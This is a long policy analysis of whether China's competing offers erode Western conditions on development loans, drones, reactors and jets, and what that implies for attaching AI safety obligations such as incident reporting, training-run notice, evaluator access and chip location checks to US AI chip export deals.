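*Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (Hernandez 2017), the best-known study, covers 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 and concludes that the World Bank attached 15 per cent fewer conditions to its loans "for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid". The tables in the working-paper version suggest a much smaller effect. At the quoted rate, a country could escape most conditions with a slightly larger Chinese programme.

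In that version, Hernandez (2015) counted the conditions in the average World Bank project for each country and year. He used a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary widely, to relate this number to the Chinese aid promised the year before. He controlled for the size and scope of the loans; the borrower's debt, income, growth and level of democracy; and how often it voted with the United States at the United Nations. He also controlled for fixed differences between countries and for changes common to all of them in a given year. Data on Chinese aid began only in 2000 and had many gaps, so the main estimate uses 126 observations.

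The estimated effect is −0.153 for each one-unit increase in the natural log of Chinese aid, which means about 2.7 times as much money. Hernandez used an exponential formula to convert this to 16 per cent. But the table describes the estimate as a marginal effect on the number of conditions, which would mean that 2.7 times as much Chinese aid removed 0.15 of a condition, about 1 per cent of the average of 16.3. The smaller effect is more plausible, because the same formula implies that a similar rise in French aid would more than triple the number of conditions.

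The effect is larger for a country that goes from no Chinese aid to a typical amount. China promised low-income African countries an average of $47 million a year, which is 17.7 on the log scale, while no aid counts as 0:

17.7 × 0.153 ≈ 2.7 fewer conditions

This is about 17 per cent of the average. The figure is rough because it applies Hernandez's estimate far from the average case for which he calculated it. It also depends on his adding one dollar to every amount so that zero would have a logarithm.

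Chinese aid may not have caused even this reduction. China chose which countries to help, and it may have chosen ones that the World Bank would have treated more gently anyway. Using the previous year's aid only partly solves this problem. The result also loses statistical significance in a version with fewer control variables (−0.101, p = 0.20). Hernandez expected richer borrowers to gain most from a rival lender, because they have more bargaining power, but he found the effect of Chinese aid only in poor countries.

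Maroof (2020), in *Assessing the Impact of China’s Aid on the World Bank Conditionality*, could not exactly reproduce the result. With updated data, the effect in Africa was −0.06, less than half as large. There was no significant effect across 132 countries.

Maroof also separated binding conditions, which a government must meet before the Bank approves the money, from "benchmarks", which only track progress. Chinese aid reduced the binding conditions in Africa but not the benchmarks, as one would expect if borrowers bargain over the demands that burden them. Only Chinese grants and cheap loans had this effect, while lending on roughly commercial terms did not. If chips work the same way, a subsidised Huawei data centre would put more pressure on Washington than Ascend chips sold at full price.

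### Which conditions borrowers resist

Counting loan conditions gives a demand to publish a report the same weight as a demand to privatise an industry. *Reassessing World Bank conditionality* (Winter, Cormier and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading this can be. A 2017 loan to Serbia had a single condition, which required the government to put at least 20 companies up for public sale. A 2014 loan to Argentina had more than 60, many as vague as "progress in strengthening the regulatory framework". The paper uses text analysis to measure how demanding the wording was in 3,641 loan agreements, and finds that this did not track the number of conditions. It finds mixed evidence on whether access to Chinese loans softened the wording. It also notes that the Bank lowered its target from twelve conditions per loan to eight in 2012, perhaps partly because of Chinese competition. Comparing borrowers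 would miss a general cut like that, because it helps all of them.

In *Negotiating over Transparency*, McLean examined what the conditions covered, using data on 807 World Bank projects from 2004 to 2017. She judged how believable a borrower's Chinese alternative was by how many Chinese projects the borrower already had and how closely it voted with China at the United Nations. Pakistan, with 280 Chinese projects, could plausibly threaten to turn to Beijing, but Argentina, which had none before 2007, could not.

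Borrowers with a believable alternative accepted fewer conditions overall, and the difference was greatest for demands that could weaken a government's hold on power, such as open budgets or independent judges. A voting record one standard deviation further from China's was associated with 1.1 more conditions on public administration, compared with an average of 2.1 among projects that had any such conditions. Governments friendly to the United States also got easier terms. McLean acknowledges that earlier findings conflict, and her study has the same problem with causation as Hernandez's, because governments that vote with China may be worse candidates for democratic reform.

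Her result fits Malaysia, which accepted checks on diversion but resisted threats to its control over data and suppliers. A partner state may likewise tolerate technical tests of AI models but oppose a duty to let foreigners see how its police or army uses them.

A borrower can also accept conditions and then ignore them. *Undermining conditionality?* (Watkins 2022) finds that in 42 countries of sub-Saharan Africa between 2000 and 2014, governments that received more Chinese finance were less likely to keep the terms of their World Bank projects. The finding held up in an instrumental-variable analysis, which tries to isolate changes in Chinese finance unrelated to the borrower's own behaviour. A government with Chinese finance expects to manage without the next World Bank loan, and it may also doubt that the Bank will risk losing a client by punishing it. Similarly, the terms of an AI chip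 licence on signing day could overstate what Washington gets. A Chinese offer that is too poor to change the contract in 2026 might still weaken compliance in 2030, when the data centre is full and Huawei has more to sell.

### Angola and Congo

Hernandez recounts the most famous case, Angola, but his estimates exclude it because the World Bank's database has no conditions for the country. Just before Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank planned to help pay for reconstruction if the government freed its markets, became more open about its finances and stopped using oil as security for short-term loans. China offered $2 billion secured on oil, repayable over 17 years at a low interest rate, and Angola accepted. By 2010 Chinese commitments there had reached about $14.5 billion. Because Hernandez studies only loans that countries accepted,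 and not those they turned down, the true effect of Chinese competition could be larger than he estimates.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo, by contrast, scaled back a Chinese deal under Western pressure. In 2008 it negotiated an agreement worth $9.2 billion, at least 90 per cent of its annual output, in which Chinese companies would build infrastructure in return for mining rights. Had it signed, it would have lost large-scale debt relief from the World Bank, the IMF and Western governments, so it cut the loan to $3 billion and stopped offering the mines as security. The Western side could insist on these changes because China was not offering to replace the debt relief. The US government had similar leverage when G42 gave up its Huawei equipment for access to Nvidia chips.

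### Armed drones

Drones are the clearest case of backfill. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a 1987 agreement among supplier states to limit the spread of missiles and similar craft. Its members have a presumption against exporting anything able to carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. The United States applied this rule to large armed drones such as the Reaper and turned down requests from the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Jordan. China, which is not a member, sold its Wing Loong and CH-4 drones to these countries or their neighbours, usually for far less than American drones cost.

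According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, China delivered about 280 combat drones to 17 countries in the decade to the early 2020s, while the United States delivered about a dozen, all to Britain and France.

Chinese drones won orders but did not always satisfy their buyers. The UAE used its Wing Loongs in combat in Libya and bought a newer version. Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale in 2019, a few years after getting them. An American inspector general reported that year that, because of maintenance problems, only one of Iraq's more than ten CH-4s was fully fit for missions.

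The Trump administration then made drone exports easier in 2018, citing foreign competition among its reasons. In 2020 it moved drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour into a less restricted export category. The UAE soon agreed to buy 18 armed Reapers, although it already had a fleet of Chinese drones. The sale later stalled, but the order suggests that a country that has bought Chinese drones may still buy American ones.

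Supporters of the backfill argument often cite this history, which shows that China will fill a gap when it has the product. In this case, the gap arose because Washington refused to sell. In the bargaining formula, a refused buyer has no American deal to compare with the Chinese one, so it will take any alternative that is better than nothing. A Gulf state offered Reapers with strict rules on their use might well have accepted them. The drone case is therefore a good guide to what happens if Washington denies licences altogether, but it is weak evidence of how strict licence conditions can be before buyers turn to China.

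### Nuclear reactors

American companies may not export reactors without a cooperation agreement under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. In 2009 the UAE signed one in which it gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel on its own territory. Both processes can produce material for bombs as well as for power stations. American officials called this commitment the "gold standard" because US law does not require it.

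French companies were competing to build the UAE's first reactors, and Abu Dhabi could probably have bought from them without accepting a ban on uranium enrichment. It accepted the ban partly because it gave up little by doing so. It had already announced in 2008 that it did not intend to enrich uranium, since it could buy fuel abroad, and the promise made a nuclear programme in the Gulf look less threatening. It also obtained a clause entitling it to terms no worse than those the United States gave any other non-nuclear-armed state in the Middle East. A South Korean consortium won the contract, worth about $20 billion. The Korean design contained American technology, so the US agreement mattered even though no American company was the main builder.

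Saudi Arabia has resisted the same ban for years. It wants to use its own uranium deposits, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that the kingdom would develop a nuclear weapon as soon as possible if Iran did. The ban would therefore take away an option that Riyadh values highly, even though the wording would be the same as Abu Dhabi's. In August 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Saudi Arabia was considering a bid from the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation. Saudi officials told the newspaper that the talks with China were a way to press the Biden administration to relax its terms, and that they would prefer Korean reactors and American expertise.

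The pressure, or patience, may have worked. In November 2025 the two governments declared that they had finished negotiating on civil nuclear cooperation. The White House promised "strong nonproliferation standards" but did not announce a ban on enrichment. In February 2026 Reuters described a report to Congress in which the administration listed enrichment among the areas of possible cooperation, subject to extra safeguards. An agreement that allowed enrichment on those conditions would be a clear retreat from the terms the UAE accepted in 2009, and the UAE could ask for the same.

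The Chinese bid is at most part of the explanation. Saudi Arabia was also negotiating with Washington over defence, investment and relations with Israel, and President Trump wanted agreements on all of these. As with the AI chips, Washington was willing to settle for less because it valued the wider relationship. The kingdom also waited through several American administrations, and a buyer that can wait gets better terms.

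Nuclear suppliers do have common rules, set by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which was formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and includes Russia and, since 2004, China. Its members agree to require international inspections and to be cautious about exporting enrichment technology, but not to make buyers renounce enrichment. A Chinese bidder can therefore offer a deal without the American ban on enrichment, though China has promised to require inspections. The Saudi dispute has been mostly about whether the buyer must renounce enrichment, which the common rules leave open.

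### The UAE and the F-35

In January 2021 the UAE agreed to buy 50 F-35 stealth fighters as part of a package worth $23 billion. American officials wanted Huawei equipment removed from the country's mobile network because they worried it could help China collect information about the aircraft. That December the UAE suspended the talks. An Emirati official cited technical requirements, "sovereign operational restrictions" and the balance of costs and benefits, so Huawei was one obstacle among several.

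Days earlier, the UAE had ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France. It said the Rafales were not a replacement for the F-35, and they lack its stealth, but they would give the air force a modern jet even if the F-35 sale fell through. France, a US ally, thus helped the UAE resist an American demand about China by acting as a rival supplier.

Two years later G42 gave up its Huawei equipment to get American chips. This was a smaller demand, since replacing one company's hardware is much easier than rebuilding a national phone network. The fallback was also different, because France sells good fighters but no country outside the American supply chain sells an accelerator that compares with Nvidia's best in the quantities G42 wanted.

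### How the cases compare with AI chips

| Market | Quality of the substitute | Supply of the substitute | Cost of switching later | Common rules among suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development loans | Close to equal | Large | Moderate | None that bind China |
| Armed drones | Good enough for many missions | Large | Low | Yes, but without China |
| Nuclear reactors | Close to equal | Several builders, all slow | Very high | Yes, with China, but no ban on enrichment |
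| Fighter jets | Good, without stealth | Moderate | High | None on phone networks |
| AI chips for training | Poor | Very small | High | None that include China |
| AI chips for inference | Fair | Enough for small orders | Moderate | None that include China |

Loans are a poor comparison for AI chips on the first two features. A dollar lent by China buys as much as one lent by the World Bank, and the work need not be worse. *Chinese Contractors and Development Project Quality*, a working paper from the Center for Global Development, found that World Bank projects did neither better nor worse when Chinese firms won more of the contract value. On Maroof's broad measure, China's finance peaked at around $70 billion in 2009, above both American and World Bank aid. Its projects were also faster. According to AidData's *Belt and Road Reboot*, infrastructure projects financed by Beijing took 2.7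 years on average, while similar projects by the World Bank and regional banks took five to ten. Huawei cannot offer anything like this to a state that wants a large campus. Yet even this competition seems to have removed only a modest share of the World Bank's conditions from the loans that countries accepted.

Chinese lending can also shrink again. Chinese analysts increasingly recommend "small and beautiful" projects, according to China Kennisnetwerk (2025), a Dutch research network on China. A borrower that rejected other lenders because it expected more large Chinese loans may find those loans harder to get.

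Borrowing from China can also make it hard for a country to stop relying on China. A discussion summary by the Carnegie Endowment (2012) describes countries that came to depend on China in important industries because their loans required them to use Chinese resources. It adds that China cut off energy funds to Indonesia in 2009 when Indonesia was reluctant to buy Chinese aircraft. A partner state that chose Huawei to escape American conditions could later face similar demands on matters unrelated to chips.

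Chinese drone sales are a reasonable comparison for a small inference project. In both cases, the Chinese product is worse but adequate, the order is small enough to fill, and the buyer can return to an American supplier without abandoning a whole industry. The main difference is that China had enough drones at home, while Huawei is short of chips.

Nuclear exports are the closest comparison to a deal for a large AI campus. There are few suppliers, the buyer commits itself for decades, and the seller's terms are meant to prevent a disaster that would reach far beyond the buyer. The comparison understates American power in one respect, because China, Russia, France and South Korea can all build a complete reactor, while Huawei could not equip a 5GW campus for years. It overstates that power in another, because a dangerous training run may look much like a harmless one from outside the data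 centre, whereas inspectors can count fuel rods and an enrichment plant is hard to hide. Chips also age within a few years, while a reactor runs for sixty, so an AI buyer has to replace its equipment far sooner. Frequent replacement gives Washington more chances to enforce its terms, but it also gives the buyer more chances to change supplier.

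## Proposed safety obligations and what they would cost the buyer

No published compute deal is known to contain a safety obligation, so nobody has seen how a buyer responds to one. The evidence consists of expert proposals, engineering assessments and rough calculations. Two US measures came close. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs and cloud companies to report very large clusters, but it was not a term of sale, and the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights would have applied to weights stored in any country, as the Carnegie Endowment noted, but it was a security condition rather than a safety one. The reporting terms in the G42 and Humain licences are secret and could include a safety duty.

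### Proposals that tie chips to safety

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The countries that make advanced chips would refuse to export large quantities of them to any state that did not meet the standards of a new International AI Agency. Each member state would require its developers to give notice of the largest training runs, explain how they protect their models, and share the results of safety tests. Companies would also report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs. These duties could become stricter over time, and developers might eventually have to request permission for a training run instead of only giving notice.

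Belfield would introduce the chip controls in four steps. The exporting countries would first register every advanced chip, then randomly audit the chain of owners, then require security features on the chips, and finally withhold chips from states outside the safety regime. The first three steps are mostly security conditions, while the last would use the same controls to enforce safety obligations.

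Belfield gives several answers to the objection that buyers will go elsewhere. Controls encourage smuggling and home-grown chips, but existing export controls already do that, and in 2024 he judged Chinese self-sufficiency to be "years if not decades away". States cannot stockpile advanced chips for long because new generations soon make them obsolete. He also expects chip-producing countries to refuse to supply a "compute haven" that undercuts their own rules. That expectation has held up well for gigawatt campuses but less well for small orders, since Huawei offered Egypt its newest chips two years later. However, Belfield's scheme restricts only large quantities, so it might not cover such a project.

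Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) relies more on compensation. Members would regulate dangerous AI at home, share AI's benefits with poorer members, and coordinate export controls against states that stay out. The shared benefits are meant to offset the cost of the rules, and O'Keefe expects them to compete with "more laissez-faire offers" of Chinese aid. He suggests subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. He concedes that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the scheme unless China joined.

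Both schemes need a way to check what people do with the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 technical methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but a tamper-resistant meter that counts calculations on the chip has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the meter and another four years before enough chips carry it. Counting from the paper's date of April 2026, that would be between late 2031 and 2034. Huawei could have much more to sell by then, so an obligation that depends on such a meter might take effect after the American advantage has shrunk.

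### Which projects a size threshold would cover

Belfield and many regulators think a training run deserves attention if it uses more than 10²⁶ calculations. An Nvidia H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed does 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, so one chip would need about 7,900 years to reach that threshold. The cluster Huawei offered Egypt equals about 1,000 H100s and would need about eight years. The 35,000 chips approved for a Gulf company could finish in under three months even if each were no faster than an H100, and the full Abu Dhabi campus could finish in little more than a day.

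A threshold at this level would therefore cover only projects too large for Huawei to supply. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, which the Egyptian cluster could reach in nine or ten months.

More efficient training methods could undo this advantage. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) uses DeepSeek to argue that developers can improve models without the most advanced chips. If the calculations needed for a given level of ability halve every year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ calculations in 2026 will take a sixteenth as many in 2030. Egypt's cluster could then do it in six months. Regulators could lower the threshold in response, but the duties would then apply to buyers with a usable Chinese alternative.

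### The five duties

A buyer can avoid a duty written into a chip licence by using other chips. Belfield and O'Keefe propose that each member state write the duties into its own law instead, where they could cover every data centre, including one filled with Ascend chips. Malaysia could then avoid the duties only by leaving the agreement, and its whole data centre industry would lose access to Nvidia chips if it left.

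**Incident reporting** is cheap for a large buyer. Ten compliance staff at an assumed $200,000 a year each would cost $10 million over five years, or 1 per cent of a $1 billion chip order. The same staff would add 25 per cent to an order of about $40 million, which is what Nvidia chips matching the memory bandwidth of Huawei's Egyptian offer would cost. A small buyer would need an exemption or much simpler reporting.

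The AI Act already requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents, so a similar duty would add less work for a Gulf developer that sells such models in Europe. Secrecy is a harder problem, because an incident report can reveal a security failure or a military project. A buyer would more readily agree to report to its own regulator than to Washington, although the United States would then learn less. If the reporting duty exists only in the licence, the buyer could end it by moving its AI work to Chinese chips.

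**Notice of large training runs** costs almost nothing if the developer sends it while planning the run. Belfield gives no price but expects complying with such rules to cost a small fraction of a developer's total spending. If the developer had to wait for permission, leaving 35,000 B300s idle for 30 days would cost up to $181 million at the late November 2026 rental price of $7.19 per chip-hour. The cost would be lower if the operator rented the chips to someone else during the wait.

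A government would also need a way to find unreported runs. Ansari describes software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has tested it systematically against users who try to disguise their work, and one error in twenty would cause many false alarms at a data centre with thousands of jobs. A buyer could legally avoid a notice duty in a US licence by using Chinese chips, but would struggle to get enough of them for a run of this size.

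**Access for outside evaluators** mainly delays releases and reduces secrecy. In Belfield's scheme, government institutes or other independent testers would examine a model before release and might need its weights. They could eventually require more tests or more training before allowing its release. If a closed model is four months ahead of the best open Chinese one, a two-month examination would halve its lead.

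Companies also fear that inspectors will expose trade secrets. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for this reason. Sharing the weights also creates another place they could be stolen from, so this duty conflicts somewhat with protecting them. A government that runs a surveillance system may object even more strongly than a company, and buying Chinese hardware would let it keep American-appointed testers out.

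**Protecting model weights** is mostly a security condition, but it also serves safety because terrorists could misuse a stolen model. Belfield cites a five-level RAND scale. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but as of 2024 no company had reached it. The top levels are meant to stop the most capable states and might require help from intelligence agencies. Belfield gives no cost for any level.

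A buyer with a well-guarded data centre is more likely to get an American developer's newest closed model. The developer would probably not put that model on Huawei hardware, so a buyer that chose Huawei's Ascend chips would escape the American security standard but lose the models it protects. A data centre that runs only published open-weight models has no secret weights to guard. Washington would need a new legal basis to impose that standard, because the November 2026 rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule also ended the Diffusion Rule's programme for approved data centres, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

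Some safety proposals would build on a security condition, **chip location checks**. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Belfield writes that a chip in China would reply a few microseconds later than one in Europe, but the difference would be far larger. Light in a fibre travels about 200 metres in a microsecond, so 8,000 kilometres of cable adds about 80 milliseconds to the round trip. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. The method could show that a chip registered in Kuala Lumpur is not in Shenzhen, but it could not easily distinguish a chip in Johor from one in Singapore.

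Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that chipmakers could add this function through a software update, so it should cost little money. In April 2026, Congress was also considering a Chip Security Act that would require companies to verify the location of AI chips. If it passes, buyers will face this check whether or not a compute deal mentions safety.

A remote off-switch would be a much heavier demand. In one version that Belfield discusses, a chip slows down or stops unless it keeps receiving signed permission. Suppose a buyer sees a 5 per cent chance each year that Washington will permanently withhold that permission. If a data centre would otherwise produce equal value in each of five years, the buyer's expected loss is about 14 per cent of the total, far more than a compliance office would cost a Gulf state. The UAE's licence-free access could lapse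 in April 2027, so a buyer might reasonably assume a higher risk. Huawei's chips would avoid an American switch, but the buyer would have to trust that they had no Chinese one.

### Three buyers

The formula c* = U − pH + s gives the heaviest burden a buyer will accept. The table sets the American deal at 100 for each buyer, so the other values are percentages of it. All the ranges are assumptions informed by evidence on Huawei's supply and bids, not measurements.

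| | Gulf state | Malaysia | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Gigawatt campus | National AI cloud | Small government project |
| Value of the Chinese offer if it arrives and works (H) | 20–40 | 50–80 | 70–120 |
| Chance that it does (p) | 0–10% | 40–80% | 60–90% |
| Expected penalties for choosing it (s) | 10–30 | 5–25 | 0–15 |
| Lowest c* | 100 | 41 | −8 |
| c* at the midpoints | 100 | 76 | 36 |
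| Highest c* | 100 | 100 | 73 |

For the Gulf state, no combination in the table makes the Chinese offer better than buying nothing, so c* stays at 100. Only large Chinese progress would lower it. Even if H rose to 60 and p to 50 per cent by 2030, with s at 10, c* would still be 80. An off-switch that cost 14 would be well within that limit, and so would a long wait for permission.

Washington's next natural opportunity to ask for a safety obligation is the renewal of G42's licence-free access, but vague wording would weaken the obligation. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* reports that G42's former Chinese investments passed to another investment vehicle controlled by the same Emirati official, the national security adviser. A state could similarly meet a loosely written testing duty only on paper, for example by appointing a friendly evaluator.

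Malaysia's result depends most on whether Huawei can deliver. With the other inputs at their midpoints, raising the chance that it does (p) from 40 to 80 per cent lowers the limit c* from 89 to 63. Varying American penalties in the same way moves c* between 66 and 86, and varying the quality of the Chinese system moves it between 67 and 85. A compliance office costing $10 million would be about 2 per cent of the national cloud's budget, so simple reporting fits easily within even the lowest limit of 41.

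The buyer's cost, c, could be much larger than the cost of the paperwork, because Malaysian ministers object to rules made in Washington and Chinese tenants might leave to keep their training runs secret. If a third of Malaysia's Chinese owners and tenants left, about 15 per cent of the country's data centre capacity would need new customers. Reporting to a Malaysian regulator would ease the ministers' objection, but might not ease the tenants' concern about secrecy.

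Egypt's answer depends mainly on what its government wants the computers for. H can exceed 100 because Huawei and iFlytek offered a surveillance system that American companies might not be willing or allowed to supply. With the other inputs at their midpoints, c* falls from 55 when H is 70 to about 18 when H is 120. The same compliance office would cost 25 per cent as much as the hardware in a comparable American offer, which is within that range, so it could decide the sale. At the worst values in the table, Egypt prefers Huawei even if the American deal has no conditions.

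These results depend on the width of the ranges. A wider range for penalties would make s matter more for both Malaysia and Egypt.

### Paying the buyer to accept

An inducement raises the value of the American deal or offsets the burden of its conditions. President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to help American companies sell packages of chips, cloud services and models abroad. Federal agencies can support the packages with loans, guarantees and other finance. The order lists cybersecurity as part of a package but does not require tests for dangerous capabilities.

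Cheap loans could cover much of the cost. Suppose a buyer borrows $1 billion at two percentage points below the market rate and repays the principal in ten equal annual instalments. It saves $110 million in interest before discounting, enough for eleven of the $10 million compliance offices. On a $40 million loan, the saving is only $4.4 million, less than half the cost of one office. Small buyers would therefore need a grant or free technical help as well as a cheaper loan.

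Washington would be competing with Chinese public money, as Lawfare reports that Beijing spends more than Washington on deploying AI infrastructure abroad. Lawfare suggests using Gulf capital to finance American clouds in poorer countries, as G42 and Microsoft planned to do in Kenya. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, recommended public investment vehicles and better access to AI applications, partly to reduce demand for nationally owned computing power. That approach might suit a country that wants a medical chatbot, but it would do little for Malaysia, which wants control of the machines. The US offered Malaysia $50 million for its cloud, with no published safety obligation.

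O'Keefe warns that a state could take chips and model weights as its share of the benefits and then leave the agreement. Delivering them in stages would reduce that risk, as would lending computing capacity that stays in another country. Lending may be the safest option for Washington, but a buyer that worries about American pressure will value capacity it can lose overnight less than chips in its own building.

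### A common minimum with China

If China attached the same duty to its own chips and services, a buyer could no longer escape it by switching. The Chinese offer would then be worth H − c instead of H, and the buyer would accept the American one if

U − c ≥ p(H − c) − s

which gives

c ≤ c* ÷ (1 − p)

The burden still cannot exceed U, because the buyer can reject both offers. In an Egyptian case near the difficult end of the table, with H at 110, p at 85 per cent and s at zero, Egypt would accept a burden of up to 6.5 if only the American offer carried it, but up to 43 if both offers did. In the worst case, where c* is −8, a common minimum does not help, because Egypt would prefer the Chinese offer even if neither carried the duty.

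The United States and China have started to talk about AI safety but have agreed to nothing like this. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what it calls super intelligence, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The announcement did not define "incident". Trump also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its technology to China, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported.

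Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Testing and incident alerts match two of the five duties, but sharing a testing method does not oblige anyone to use it.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump went further and spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for permanent human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump,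 calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions duties on the chips, clouds or models that either country sells to others.

China has good reasons to undercut the United States instead. Its chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so lighter terms are one of the few advantages it can offer a foreign buyer. It could also present American safety obligations as interference while promoting its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* (2025) reports that Xi said the organisation could set rules and make AI a "public good". Talks without a result may also suit Beijing. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thinks Xi's aim at the summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". China would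 probably ask for looser chip controls in return for its cooperation, but Washington is tightening them.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that every state has reason to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and that one state's loss of control over its AI would threaten all the others. A biological attack planned with a model that China had supplied to a third country could kill people in China. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements even as they competed to sell nuclear power technology. China later joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group and accepted its rules on inspections.

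Of the five duties, the shared interest is strongest for incident alerts and basic tests of whether a model helps people make weapons, because both governments would benefit from the information. China has little reason to endorse location checks designed to keep Nvidia chips out of China. It would also distrust American evaluators, and Belfield lists American fear of Chinese espionage as one obstacle to including China in an inspection agency.

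Timing makes a bargain harder. China cannot yet export enough chips for a very large training cluster, so it would give up very little in 2026 by promising to require notice of training runs on such exports. But the United States hardly needs that promise while Gulf states have no alternative to US chips. Once Huawei can equip a large campus abroad, the promise would be worth much more to the United States, and China would give up more by making it.
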